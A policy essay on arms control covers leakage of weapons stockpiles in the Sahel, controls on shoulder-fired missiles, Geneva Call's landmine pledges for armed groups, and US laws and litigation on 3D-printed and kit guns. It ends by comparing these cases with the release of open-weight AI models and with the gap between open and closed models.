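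Conflict Armament Research concluded in 2016 that Libya had not supplied most of the illicit weapons in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, since 2011, although many accounts treat it as the main source. Many of the weapons had come from Mali, Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic, where governments had also lost control of their stocks. The flow from Libya had fallen since 2014, partly because neighbouring countries were intercepting more weapons and partly because Libyans wanted them for their own renewed civil war.

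But Libya's weapons contributed to some of the later losses by helping armed groups become strong enough to raid other governments' armouries. After the 2012 rebellion, extremist groups overran army and police bases in northern Mali and took the weapons there, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Firearms Trafficking in the Sahel* (2022). National armies are now one of the region's main sources of illicit guns, through battlefield capture, theft and corrupt sales. Counting only the guns that came from Libya therefore understates the damage.

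More recent evidence fits this pattern. Conflict Armament Research's *Point-Blank* traces at least a fifth of the weapons seized from jihadist groups in the central Sahel between 2015 and 2023 to the official stocks of eight African countries. Many of the more than 700 weapons in the sample date from the 1960s and 1970s, according to a commentary on the findings in ReliefWeb's *Point-Blank*, so they could have leaked at any time over several decades.

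Better locks would have made little difference in Libya once the guards had fled or joined a militia. Secure storage works against thieves and dishonest officers, but only while the government functions. Only a smaller arsenal would have limited the looting, and Qaddafi, who liked to arm rebels abroad, had no reason to consider his weapons surplus.

### Why the major powers acted on anti-aircraft missiles

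One person or a small team can bring down an airliner with a shoulder-fired missile, also known as a man-portable air defence system (MANPADS). These missiles have hit more than 60 civilian aircraft since 1975 and killed over 1,000 civilians, according to *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 RAND Corporation study by Zeigler, Hou and colleagues. Mines and explosive remnants now kill nearly twice as many people in a single year. Yet the major powers, which had refused the mine ban and weakened the rules on rifles, agreed to strict controls on these missiles within about a year.

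They did so after terrorists fired two missiles at an Israeli airliner near Mombasa, Kenya, in November 2002. Both missed. *The U.S. Interagency MANPADS Taskforce*, a US State Department account, describes this as the moment the world became aware of the threat. Most earlier attacks had happened in civil wars, and almost two-thirds of them in Africa. Mombasa was a holiday resort in a country at peace, so governments elsewhere could easily imagine a similar attack at their own airports.

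Russia and the United States also had military reasons to act. Small Arms Survey's *Locking onto Target* (2005) notes that insurgents found the missiles useful in Chechnya and Iraq, where the two countries had troops. A photograph in the same chapter shows Taliban soldiers with American-made Stinger missiles around a hijacked Indian airliner in 1999. The CIA had given Stingers to Afghan fighters in the 1980s and later tried to buy them back.

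In December 2003 the 33 governments of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates arms export controls and includes the United States and Russia, agreed to tighten their rules on exporting shoulder-fired missiles. In *Elements for Export Controls of Man-Portable Air Defence Systems (MANPADS)* (2003), they affirmed that they "apply strict national controls" on these exports, including missiles that need a crew. They amended the rules in 2007.

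China is not in the Wassenaar group, but it belongs to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, which issued its own declarations on shoulder-fired missiles from 2003 to 2005. In July 2003, European and North American governments promised to encourage better storage and the disposal of surplus missiles, according to the G8 Research Group's *2003 Evian Final Compliance Report*.

None of the agreements on shoulder-fired missiles is a treaty. The major powers supported them because the missiles threatened their citizens and soldiers, and because the rules let them keep their own missiles. Rifles kill far more people, but mostly in poorer countries, and a limit on rifle exports would have reduced the big producers' trade much more.

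### How many missiles are gone, and did it help?

The United States and other countries destroyed more than 32,500 shoulder-fired missiles in over 30 countries between 2003 and 2011, according to AIN's *State Department* (2011). Code and Dagger's *US Says It's Destroyed 40,000+ MANPADS, Global Threat Remains* reports that the State Department's total was more than 41,000 by 2021, but this figure also includes anti-tank missiles. The rate of destruction therefore fell from about 4,000 a year to fewer than 900. The most likely reason is that governments that were glad to dispose of old missiles did so early, so the remaining missiles were held by governments that wanted to keep them and armed groups that would not cooperate.

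Factories had made more than a million shoulder-fired missiles by 2011, so the programme had destroyed only about 3 per cent of them. It may have destroyed a much larger share of the usable missiles, since armies have fired many of the others and some no longer work. Nobody has a reliable count of how many remain.

The record of attacks looks better. RAND found no attempt to shoot down a civilian aircraft with a shoulder-fired missile between 2007 and 2019. But attacks had been most common during the civil wars of the 1980s and 1990s, which the Cold War had often fuelled, and some decline was likely as those wars ended.

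Armed groups still had missiles. RAND listed 57 groups that had or probably had them, and Libya's depots had supplied rebels in several more countries after 2011. Some groups had fired theirs at military aircraft, so they knew how to use them. They may not have wanted to attack airliners, or may have wanted to keep the missiles for defence against helicopters and jets. Many of the missiles were also decades old. The controls probably kept dangerous groups from getting some newer missiles, but they cannot on their own explain the twelve-year lull in attacks on airliners.

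### New production

Destroying a stockpile has a lasting effect only if nobody refills it, and ammunition stocks can be refilled quickly. Small Arms Survey's *Regional profiles of illicit small-calibre ammunition (2015-2021)* examines seized cartridges from the Caribbean, Europe, the central Sahel and the Middle East. In every region, some had reached criminals or armed groups within about a year of leaving the factory. Investigators would more easily find where cartridges were diverted if each one carried its production lot number, but very few do.

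According to UNODC, traffickers have also been bringing newly made assault rifles from Libya to markets in northern Mali since 2019, despite a UN embargo that UN experts call "ineffective". Destroying every weapon looted in 2011 would not have stopped these rifles from arriving.

The same could happen with mines. India's army ordered 700,000 mines of a new Indian-made type and reportedly received the first at the end of 2021. That order is more than twice the size of the stock that Greece has been trying to destroy since before 2008. South Korea, which last made anti-personnel mines in 2011, plans to mass-produce a new type in 2030 and 2031. India and South Korea never joined the treaty, but Poland and Finland did, and both now plan to make mines again.

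Destroying their stockpiles has at least delayed those two countries from laying new mines. They have to buy any mines beyond those they kept for training and wait for factories to make them, whereas Russia can take its mines from a depot.

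## Getting armed groups to give up landmines

Only states can join the Mine Ban Treaty, so it left out a large share of the people laying mines. Destroying government stockpiles also cannot disarm rebels who make their own mines. Geneva Call's *The Involvement of Armed Non-State Actors in the Landmine Problem* (2004) counted 60 armed groups in 21 countries that used landmines in 2003 and 2004. They made up more than a quarter of the roughly 200 groups then active, and only 21 of them admitted using mines.

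Geneva Call is a Swiss humanitarian organisation with roots in the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. It tries to persuade armed groups to accept rules of war that they had no part in writing.

### The Deed of Commitment

In 2000 Geneva Call launched the Deed of Commitment, a substitute for the Mine Ban Treaty that armed groups can sign. An armed group's leaders sign the deed at a ceremony in Geneva, and the cantonal government keeps the document, according to Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* The deed is legally a one-sided declaration, so no government has to sign alongside the group or recognise it.

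Armed groups that sign the standard text, which Geneva Call (2023) publishes, admit that mines have "limited military utility" and do far more harm than good, and promise never to use, make or transfer them. This promise is in one respect wider than a government's, because the version that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces covers anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off, which the treaty permits. It also covers home-made devices that the victim triggers, but not bombs that a fighter sets off by remote control.

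Signatories must also help with mine clearance, accept monitoring, and enforce the ban among their own fighters through orders, training and punishment. They report on what they have done, outside organisations pass on what they see, and Geneva Call sends missions to the field. In its progress report for 2007, Geneva Call wrote that 29 groups, nearly all the signatories at the time, had cooperated with monitoring, and that 21 had "reportedly" taken steps to enforce the ban. The qualifier shows how much Geneva Call depended on what the groups told it.

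Landmine Monitor counts 48 groups that have signed the Deed. Another 20 renounced mines in their own declarations, and a few did so in peace accords or a joint statement by rebels. That brings the total since 1997 to at least 70. Nobody can give an exact number, because groups split, disappear or become part of a government. No group made a new pledge between January 2024 and October 2025.

The signatories are also concentrated in a few wars. *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, lists 41 signatories up to 2009, of which 17 were in Somalia, six in Myanmar and six in Iran.

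Geneva Call (2008) reported that signatories had destroyed more than 16,000 stockpiled mines by late 2008, and acknowledged that this was few by government standards. It later reported that the Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara, destroyed its last 2,485 mines in January 2019, bringing its total to 20,493. These numbers are small, but a rebel group's mines are more likely to be laid than those in the depot of a country at peace, so destroying each one probably prevents more harm.

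Inspections are the weakest part of the system. Geneva Call carried out its first verification mission in 2002, but in 2011 one of its officers told Gleditsch and colleagues that such missions had not been systematic or regular. Florquin, an analyst quoted by ReliefWeb, blames unresponsive groups, fighting, and governments that stop monitors from travelling.

### An inquiry in the Philippines

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a Muslim rebel army on the southern Philippine island of Mindanao, signed the Deed in 2000. Fighting with the government escalated in August 2008. By the following May, Geneva Call had identified more than 20 allegations that the MILF was laying mines. The government had made most of these allegations, and the MILF denied them all.

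Both sides agreed to an inquiry, which took place from 17 to 26 November 2009. Chris Rush of Geneva Call led the team, with a Belgian professor of international law and a technical specialist from the Mines Advisory Group. They visited the sites, examined devices that had allegedly come from them, and interviewed witnesses. Members of the two sides' ceasefire committees went with them to provide security. Geneva Call gave the findings as follows:

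| What the team examined | Had somebody used a mine? | Was the MILF responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| One series of incidents | Yes | "Substantial grounds" to think it may have been |
| Another series of incidents | Yes | Not established |
| A single incident | More likely than not | Similar grounds for suspicion |
| Another single incident | No | Does not arise |

All the confirmed mines were improvised. The team found no evidence that the MILF's leaders knew of or approved any use by their forces.

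The delay was a major reason the result was unclear. Arranging the mission took more than a year, and Geneva Call's president said that this had damaged the evidence and made it harder to establish responsibility. Improvised mines would have been hard to attribute anyway, since they carry no factory marks. The escorts may also have made some witnesses cautious, though the team could hardly have reached the sites without them.

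The only penalty for breaking the Deed is publicity, and a group is hard to shame when nobody can show what it did. Geneva Call's *Investigation in the Philippines finds evidence of AP mine use* (2010) nevertheless put the suspicion against the MILF on record. Eric David, the team's legal expert, believed this was the first inquiry of its kind to have the consent of both a government and the rebels fighting it.

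### Why some groups sign and others refuse

Rebels who want their own state have the clearest motive to sign, because they need other governments to recognise it. In *Can International Humanitarian Law Restrain Armed Groups?*, Konaev and Fazal (2018) found that strong secessionist groups were the most likely to sign. They were almost 60 per cent more likely to do so than weak secessionist groups, for whom mines are a cheap way to hold off a better-equipped army. Konaev and Fazal point out that secessionists who expect recognition in return will almost certainly be disappointed. A more practical reward is help with mine clearance. Geneva Call belongs to a network that helps to direct money for this work, which matters in a place like Iraqi Kurdistan, where there is at least one mine for every inhabitant.

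Groups also have to live among the people their mines injure. The MILF said its own people would suffer if the use of mines continued, according to the ICRC's case study. The study also links the pledge to the peace talks of 2001. A negotiating group may want to show that its leaders can keep a promise, or to embarrass the government into making the same one. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A), which fought for the south of Sudan, signed in October 2001, and the Sudanese government joined the treaty two years later. Gleditsch and colleagues found some sign that governments follow rebels in making such commitments, but the evidence comes from only three cases.

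Peace talks can lead an armed group to start removing mines even if it hasn't signed the Deed. From 2006, Geneva Call tried to persuade the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), then a large guerrilla army, to sign it, but failed. FARC began removing mines in 2015 as part of its negotiations with the government.

The Free Aceh Movement, a separatist group in Indonesia, refused to pledge to give up landmines because the Indonesian government would not allow verification missions. The group feared that without them it could never disprove a false accusation. Its refusal had little to do with the usefulness of mines. The rebels wanted monitoring, even though it usually looks like a burden on the group that accepts it. By blocking it, the government deprived Indonesian civilians of a pledge that might have protected them.

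### Does signing change what a group does?

Comparing groups that signed the Deed with groups that did not can mislead, because groups choose whether to sign. A group that has already given up mines loses nothing by promising not to use them. The SPLM/A had stopped using mines before it signed, so its later restraint is not evidence that the Deed works. The comparison can also understate the Deed's effect, because Geneva Call mostly approaches groups that use mines, and its signatories may start out using them more than the groups it never contacted.

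Gleditsch and colleagues tried to correct for this. Their data paired governments with the armed groups fighting them, in countries where Geneva Call was active, up to 2009. In a simple comparison, signatories were no less likely than other groups to use mines in a given year. The researchers then estimated together whether the government joined the treaty, whether the group signed the Deed, and whether the group used mines, which allows for unmeasured traits that affect both signing and mine use. With this correction, signing significantly reduced mine use. The estimates suggest that the simple comparison hid the effect because groups more inclined to use mines, for reasons the data didn't capture, were also more inclined to sign.

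The correction had the opposite result for governments. Joining the Mine Ban Treaty at first seemed to reduce their mine use, but the effect disappeared once the researchers corrected for the fact that governments not using mines were more likely to join. This supports the sceptical view that many states gave up only what they did not need. However, the sample contains only countries with armed conflicts, so the study did not test whether the treaty restrained countries such as France or Japan.

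The finding about armed groups is encouraging but fragile, because it appears under only one statistical model and the data on mine use are poor. Lacking better data, the researchers used a measure that also counts remote-controlled bombs. A group that switched from mines to such bombs would have kept its promise, but the data would show no change.

The study also found that larger groups were more likely to sign and that groups holding territory were less likely to. This makes military sense, since mines are most useful for defending ground. Konaev and Fazal are more confident about the results and write that signatories show "very high levels of compliance", citing the groups' disclosures about their stocks and their reports of violations. These are good evidence of cooperation but weaker evidence about mines that nobody reported.

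### Who is laying mines now

Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found new mine use by non-state groups in twelve countries. ABC News lists them as Colombia, India, Pakistan, Benin, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali, Niger, Nigeria and Togo. Militias in Myanmar also use mines widely. All of the twelve except India and Pakistan belong to the treaty, so a government's membership does not stop its opponents from using mines.

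Of the twelve countries on the list, only India had any signatories of the Deed by 2009. The groups that Landmine Monitor's 2025 edition names in West Africa are mostly jihadist. They include Jama'a Nusrat ul-Islam wa al-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate, in Mali, Burkina Faso, Benin and Togo, and Boko Haram and the local branch of Islamic State in Niger and Nigeria. In India, the main users are Maoist insurgents.

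The best figures come from Colombia, where the authorities recorded 1,007 incidents of mine use in 2024, 13 per cent more than the year before, and another 788 in the first seven months of 2025. In Pakistan, a local partner of the landmine campaign counted five incidents in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 43 in 2024. Such counts are uncertain, particularly in the Sahel, where it is often impossible to confirm whether the victim set off the device.

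Many of these mines are improvised, and MAG reports that their growing use is further contaminating areas that are already densely mined. Improvised mines also make a pledge harder to check. The Polisario Front had a finite stock of mines, which it could count and blow up. A group that makes its own can destroy every mine it has and replace them later, so monitors have to rely on its leaders' intentions and on any mines found in the ground.

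Mines can even earn armed groups money. In May 2024 the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group in Myanmar, took control of the country's heavily mined border with Bangladesh. It opened paths through the minefields and charged people to use them. One woman travelling for medical treatment paid 10,000 kyat (a little under five dollars) each for herself and her brother.

### Does a pledge reward rebels?

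Governments object that a ceremony in Geneva lets men they regard as terrorists sign documents as if they were diplomats. A group may also win credit for renouncing a weapon it hardly needs while it keeps killing civilians in other ways. Turkey has consistently refused to let Geneva Call into the country.

Konaev and Fazal reply that keeping monitors out makes the problem worse, because a group can then announce good intentions that nobody checks. The Philippine government took a different view from Turkey's and helped the investigators, saying that the inquiry would help hold the MILF to its promise. The inquiry found that mines had gone off and that MILF forces might have laid them, and this published finding carried more weight than the government's own accusations.

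The Deed does give rebels some legitimacy, as critics object. That legitimacy is much of the reason they sign, and the fear of losing it is one of the few reasons to comply. Granting it in return for a promise to give up landmines is worthwhile if monitors can enter the group's territory and will publish what they find. Where monitors cannot enter, the group gains legitimacy whether or not it keeps its promise, and the objection is hard to answer.

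### Which groups a pledge can reach

A pledge is most likely to work with a large, political group that can fight without mines and whose leaders control their fighters. The group must also care about the opinion of people who oppose mines. Henrique Garbino, a former Brazilian army officer who studies mine use at the Swedish Defence University, compared the MILF with two other Philippine groups, the communist New People's Army and the Islamist Abu Sayyaf. The university's *Understanding restraint in civil wars* summarises the conclusion that a group's restraint depends on the audiences it relies on. A jihadist group that gets its money and recruits from people who admire its violence has little to gain from signing a pledge in Geneva.

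Splinter groups are also hard to reach, because a pledge binds only the fighters who stay under the leaders who made it. FARC gave up mines in its peace accord, but dissidents who broke away were responsible for 708 of Colombia's 1,007 incidents in 2024. A promise made in a peace deal may also end if fighting resumes. Eight armed groups in Myanmar agreed in a 2015 ceasefire to stop planting mines, but that commitment seems to have lapsed since the 2021 military coup. Criminal gangs and people acting alone are even harder to reach, because they usually have no political cause to advance by signing and often no command to enforce a ban.

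Groups that will never sign may respond to arguments other than humanitarian law. Garbino suggests appealing to what matters to them, such as the danger mines pose to their own fighters. Swedish Defence University's *Doctoral thesis sheds new light on restraint in war* (2026) also reports Garbino's finding that Colombian guerrillas laid more mines in areas where civilians supported the guerrillas. Where those communities were well organised, though, the guerrillas put the mines farther from homes and other places civilians used.

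## Home-made guns and downloadable gun designs

Armed groups that make their own mines do not need anyone's stockpile, and more and more people can get guns in a similar way. The rules on small arms assume that guns come from licensed factories, which mark them and keep records. But people also make guns outside this system. Village blacksmiths make shotguns, and other people convert alarm pistols to fire real bullets or assemble weapons from kits. Some use a 3D printer, which builds objects in layers from a digital file. In that case, part of what a government has to control is a file, as with an open-weight AI model.

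### The fight over the first files

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol without a serial number. It was the first widely known printable pistol. The US State Department ordered the company to take the files down because they broke arms export rules, according to The Washington Times (2018). The department considered posting a file on an open website to be exporting it, because people abroad could download it.

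The company sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its right to free speech. An appeals court left that question open in 2016, and in January 2018 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The government settled that June, under a new president, although it had not lost the case. It agreed to pay about $40,000 in legal fees and to confirm in writing that the files were "approved for public release (i.e., unlimited distribution) in any form" (quoted in Snopes, 2018).

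Downloads resumed in late July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued almost at once, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle temporarily blocked the files, as Fleishman (2018) reported. New Jersey's attorney general had separately threatened legal action. Defense Distributed took the files off its website, but from August to November it mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. Judge Krause recounts this in the federal appeals court ruling *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

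In 2020 the federal government moved most ordinary guns from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's, which generally has looser rules. The Commerce Department still required a licence to post ready-to-print files for certain gun parts on the open internet. After another lawsuit by the states, the change took effect for gun files in 2021. Defense Distributed also sued the State Department for breaking the 2018 settlement, but a Texas judge ended that claim in March 2023, according to Law360's *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*.

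### What taking the files down achieved

These orders affected one company more than they affected what people could find online. Anybody who had downloaded the Liberator files could keep them and pass them on, and other designers soon published their own designs. *Technological Developments in Small Arms* (Nicolin, Domit and colleagues, 2026), a UNIDIR guide for diplomats, shows several newer designs that are more capable than the Liberator. It also finds that detailed guidance is easy to get, mostly on mainstream websites rather than encrypted platforms or the dark web.

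Defense Distributed has offered files online again since 2020. It now screens visitors and turns away people outside the United States and people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. The legal pressure therefore changed how the best-known publisher behaves. It may also have deterred some people who would have printed a gun on impulse but would not search for a file or go through screening. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

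### Gun kits

In the United States, far more of the unmarked guns in circulation probably came from kits than from 3D printers. A kit contains the parts of a gun, but the buyer has to finish making it, so sellers argued that it was not yet legally a firearm. They could then sell it without a serial number or a background check.

In 2022 a rule from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, the federal agency that regulates guns, closed much of this gap. It requires anyone selling a kit that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun to have a licence, check the buyer's background, record the sale and make sure the gun has a serial number (Network for Public Health Law, *Bondi v. VanDerStok*). Kit makers and gun owners challenged the rule, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 on 26 March 2025, in an opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court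 Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025).

The government's victory was narrow because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the government had to show only that the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers at least some kits. Howe notes in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* that the makers of particular products can still argue that the rule does not apply to them. A kit that takes special tools or more expertise to finish may fall outside the rule.

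### State laws on files and printers

States have gone further than the federal government. In October 2025 California approved a law against knowingly helping others make guns unlawfully (GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 1263* (2025)). News From The States reports that Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington tightened their rules on printed or unmarked guns in 2026. Seventeen states now regulate or ban printed guns, according to the law review article *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*.

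State laws on 3D-printed guns differ in whether they restrict the design file or the gun. Since November 2018, New Jersey has made it a crime to send a printable gun design to anyone in the state who is not a licensed manufacturer. Colorado considered a similar ban, but the version its governor signed in May 2026 covers only making guns and parts, according to The Firearm Blog's *Colorado Governor Signs Ban on 3D-Printed Firearms Into Law*.

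New York and California are trying to regulate 3D printers themselves. New York's law, signed on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, was the first to require printers to block the production of gun parts (*As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*). The printer's software would compare each design with a library of known gun parts and reject anything similar. The requirement cannot take effect before 2029, and Fortune (2026) reports that it will be delayed further if a study group decides the technology is not ready.

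*Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026) lists California's version as one of ten gun bills. ASTM, a private standards body, must first produce a standard. The state's justice department then has two years to write its own rules, and manufacturers get more time to comply, according to Moms Demand Action, which campaigned for the law. Printers that people already own are exempt, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*.

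Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that the standard will never appear. Gun parts often have the same shape as parts of harmless objects, so Stevenson thinks no software can reliably tell them apart. Stevenson writes for the printing trade and opposes such laws, but the technical objection is serious. A strict filter would block ordinary machine parts, and a lenient one would miss altered designs. The filter could still catch exact copies of well-known files, which might stop some inexperienced users. It is harder to judge whether that would justify the burden on everyone else who owns a printer, and no state has any results yet.

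### Are gun files speech?

Defense Distributed has spent eight years fighting New Jersey over its downloadable gun designs. Its free-speech argument has some force. A government cannot normally ban a book that explains how a gun works, and the company says its files are likewise just information, which does nothing until somebody decides to use it. New Jersey can reply that a reader has to understand a book before acting on it, while a printer can follow a file its owner has never read.

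Three other appeals courts considered whether computer code is speech around 2000. Two of the cases involved professors who wanted to publish encryption programs. Both courts treated the programs as speech because programmers use code to explain ideas. One of those rulings was later withdrawn. In the third case, about software that unlocked DVDs, the court accepted that the code was speech but still upheld the restriction, which was aimed at what the software did.

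In February 2026 the appeals court for New Jersey ruled that code is not automatically protected as speech. Judge Krause wrote that the constitution protects code only when the particular use of it communicates ideas, which excludes "purely functional code". Krause cited a law professor's comparison that nobody has a free-speech right to rob a bank, even though doing so may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery. Under the ruling, judges have to consider what kind of code it is, who sends it to whom, and for what purpose.

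The court ruled against Defense Distributed because the company had listed its file types without explaining what each file contained or how people used it. The lower court had invited the company to add these details, but the company declined. The court did not decide whether gun files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the decision improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, since the judges agreed that some code qualifies as speech. AI developers could try to argue the same for model weights.

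The company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In its petition, it says that appeals courts now disagree, and asks whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more" (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court requested a response, and the state filed one on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). By early December the justices had not said whether they would hear the case. Even a win for the company would not necessarily make it legal to distribute the files, because a court could treat them as speech and still uphold the ban, as happened with the DVD software.

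### How many home-made guns are there?

In the broadest survey, UNIDIR asked governments about craft-made guns. *The growing and multifaceted global threat* (2024), by the Small Arms Survey with UNIDIR and a Brazilian institute, reports that 58 of the 80 governments that answered said people were making or using such guns in their country. More than half of the UN's members did not answer, and governments with a problem may have been more likely to respond. The question also covered every kind of craft-made gun, not only printed ones. Researchers have found traditional hunting guns in every member state of the West African regional bloc, for example, but no African government reported printed guns.

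American police seized 1,758 privately made guns in 2016 and 19,344 in 2021. Many of these seem to have come from kits or partly finished parts. A later Justice Department report, which PBS cites, put the number recovered in crimes at nearly 27,500 in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017. The report does not include a count of printed guns. All these figures cover only guns that police recovered and reported to federal authorities, so some of the increase may have come from officers learning to recognise and report privately made guns.

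Quebec provides one of the few figures for printed guns alone. They made up as much as 14 per cent of the seized guns that the province's forensic laboratory examined in 2023, compared with about 1 per cent a year from 2016 to 2022. Police may send unusual weapons to a laboratory more often than ordinary ones, so the share among all seized guns could be lower. A single high year in one province is also weak evidence of a trend.

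Elsewhere, older methods still matter more than printing. Dutch police seize about 5,000 guns a year and estimate that 40 per cent are converted or modified. The man who killed the former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 used a crude home-made gun. But printed guns have appeared in serious cases. Brazilian police seized one from a neo-Nazi cell in 2022, and police in New York say the killer of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024 probably used one.

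Nicolin and colleagues find that printed guns are rarer in wars than in crime. Armed groups make other weapons, and the Small Arms Survey lists home-made mortars, grenade launchers and rocket launchers from places including Chechnya and Northern Ireland. But a group that can capture rifles from an army, as many have done in the Sahel, has little reason to print them. Printing is probably more attractive to a small group or a lone attacker in a country where guns are hard to buy.

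### Why an unmarked gun defeats a trace

Police normally start tracing a gun with the manufacturer's records, which they cannot do if the gun has no maker's name or serial number. When governments agreed the UN programme in 2001, they assumed that a licensed company would make each whole weapon. A person who builds a gun at home has no licence to lose and keeps no sales records, and some of the companies that sell parts are not legally gun makers either. UNIDIR's guide shows a pistol from a murder scene that somebody had built from unmarked factory parts and one unmarked home-made part.

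False markings can be worse than none, because some makers copy the marks of a real manufacturer and so send the police to a factory that never produced the gun. If the serial number belongs to a genuine weapon, the records may lead police to its innocent owner. Experts told UNIDIR that 20 to 40 per cent of international tracing requests already identify the gun wrongly or incompletely, and many officers have no training in spotting counterfeits.

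Police also miss wider patterns, because guns from the same home workshop may look unrelated. Forensic scientists are studying the traces that printed guns leave when fired. These traces could help show that a gun was printed, but they are less likely to show who printed it.

### What governments can still control

Sellers of kits and parts are the most promising point of control, because they run businesses that officials can inspect and prosecute. California tightened its rules on ghost guns (guns without serial numbers) and their parts in 2022. The number of ghost guns recovered as crime guns by police there fell by 37 per cent between 2021 and 2025, and by 17 per cent in 2025 alone, according to figures from the governor's office in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026).

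The rules may well have contributed, but the same office reported that gun homicides fell by 19 per cent in 2025, so that year's drop in ghost guns may partly reflect a general decline in gun crime. The national count was still high in 2023, the year after the federal kit rule, although guns made from kits sold before the rule would have kept turning up at crime scenes for years.

Rules on gun parts are less effective against 3D-printed guns, because many newer designs use no regulated parts. A government could regulate more parts, but some of these also have ordinary uses.

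Most people who make guns at home design them for factory-made cartridges, so strict controls on cartridges could leave them with a gun they cannot use. Such controls would help little in places where anybody can buy ammunition, and criminals get factory cartridges quickly even where the rules are strict. Some criminals in the Caribbean have also used self-loaded cartridges, and police in Europe have found crime-scene casings from companies that sell them empty for self-loading. The idea is sensible, but there is no good evidence yet that ammunition controls have reduced the use of home-made guns.

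Nicolin and colleagues doubt that governments can restrict printers without harming the many businesses that use them lawfully. They suggest that governments may do better to limit the spread of know-how. Brazilian police have tried this, and one investigation led to the removal of thousands of online videos about making guns. Defense Distributed's history suggests that such removals do little to contain designs that are already public, though they may slow the spread of new ones. New Jersey's law seems not to cover ordinary written advice, because it applies only to digital models that can program a printer.

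That leaves laws against making or possessing the guns. These laws let police act before anybody fires a shot, if they know about the gun. Many countries rely on them, but Nicolin and colleagues think the laws may have done little to stop people from making guns. Early bans in West Africa were difficult to enforce and risked driving gunsmiths into working in secret, particularly where gun-making was a traditional trade. Some countries there now license gunsmiths instead, but have struggled to register them and get them to mark their guns.

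## Where open model weights resemble these weapons and where they differ

Like a gun design, an open-weight AI model is a file that anyone can copy and nobody can take back. But one person can design a gun, whereas only a few companies can train a leading model, and the largest models need expensive computers to run. These two limits largely determine how far the rules on weapons can guide rules on open weights.

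### The leading models and what they cost to run

In early December 2026 the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot first offered it through its own servers in October. In early November it put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

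The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies since 2025. These companies include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. The best American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. According to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), Meta also plans to publish the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2 model.

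Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that giving away an expensive model attracts investors and engineers. Chinese companies are also short of chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training their next model. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, thinks the plan is to sell other products to people who come to depend on the free model. But free release can also lose money, and some Chinese labs are divided over it, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Some of these companies might therefore stop publishing weights even if no government told them to.

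Downloading a model is free, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the "3T class", which means it has about three trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, the parameters would fill about three terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Webster writes that running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

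Most people who use such a model therefore pay a company that already has the hardware. Moonshot charges $2 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) that a customer sends to K3.1 Pro, and $10 for every million the model produces. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model from the American company Anthropic, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

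Smaller models are much cheaper to run. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less. If that still holds, hardware costs only delay access to a given ability for people without much money.

### How far behind the closed models they are

The open-closed gap is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one. During that time, the developer can still monitor users and cut them off, and other people can prepare.

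*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines several tests. For each open-weight model, the gap is the number of days between the market release of the first closed model with at least the same score and the public release of the open model's weights. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 days for K3.1 Pro in November. These figures show no steady trend. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

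A gap measured on release day will grow until the next open-weight release. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because a month had passed without a better open model. Raschka's method also counts only models that the public could use. A company may have had an equally good model in private for months, which would make the true gap longer.

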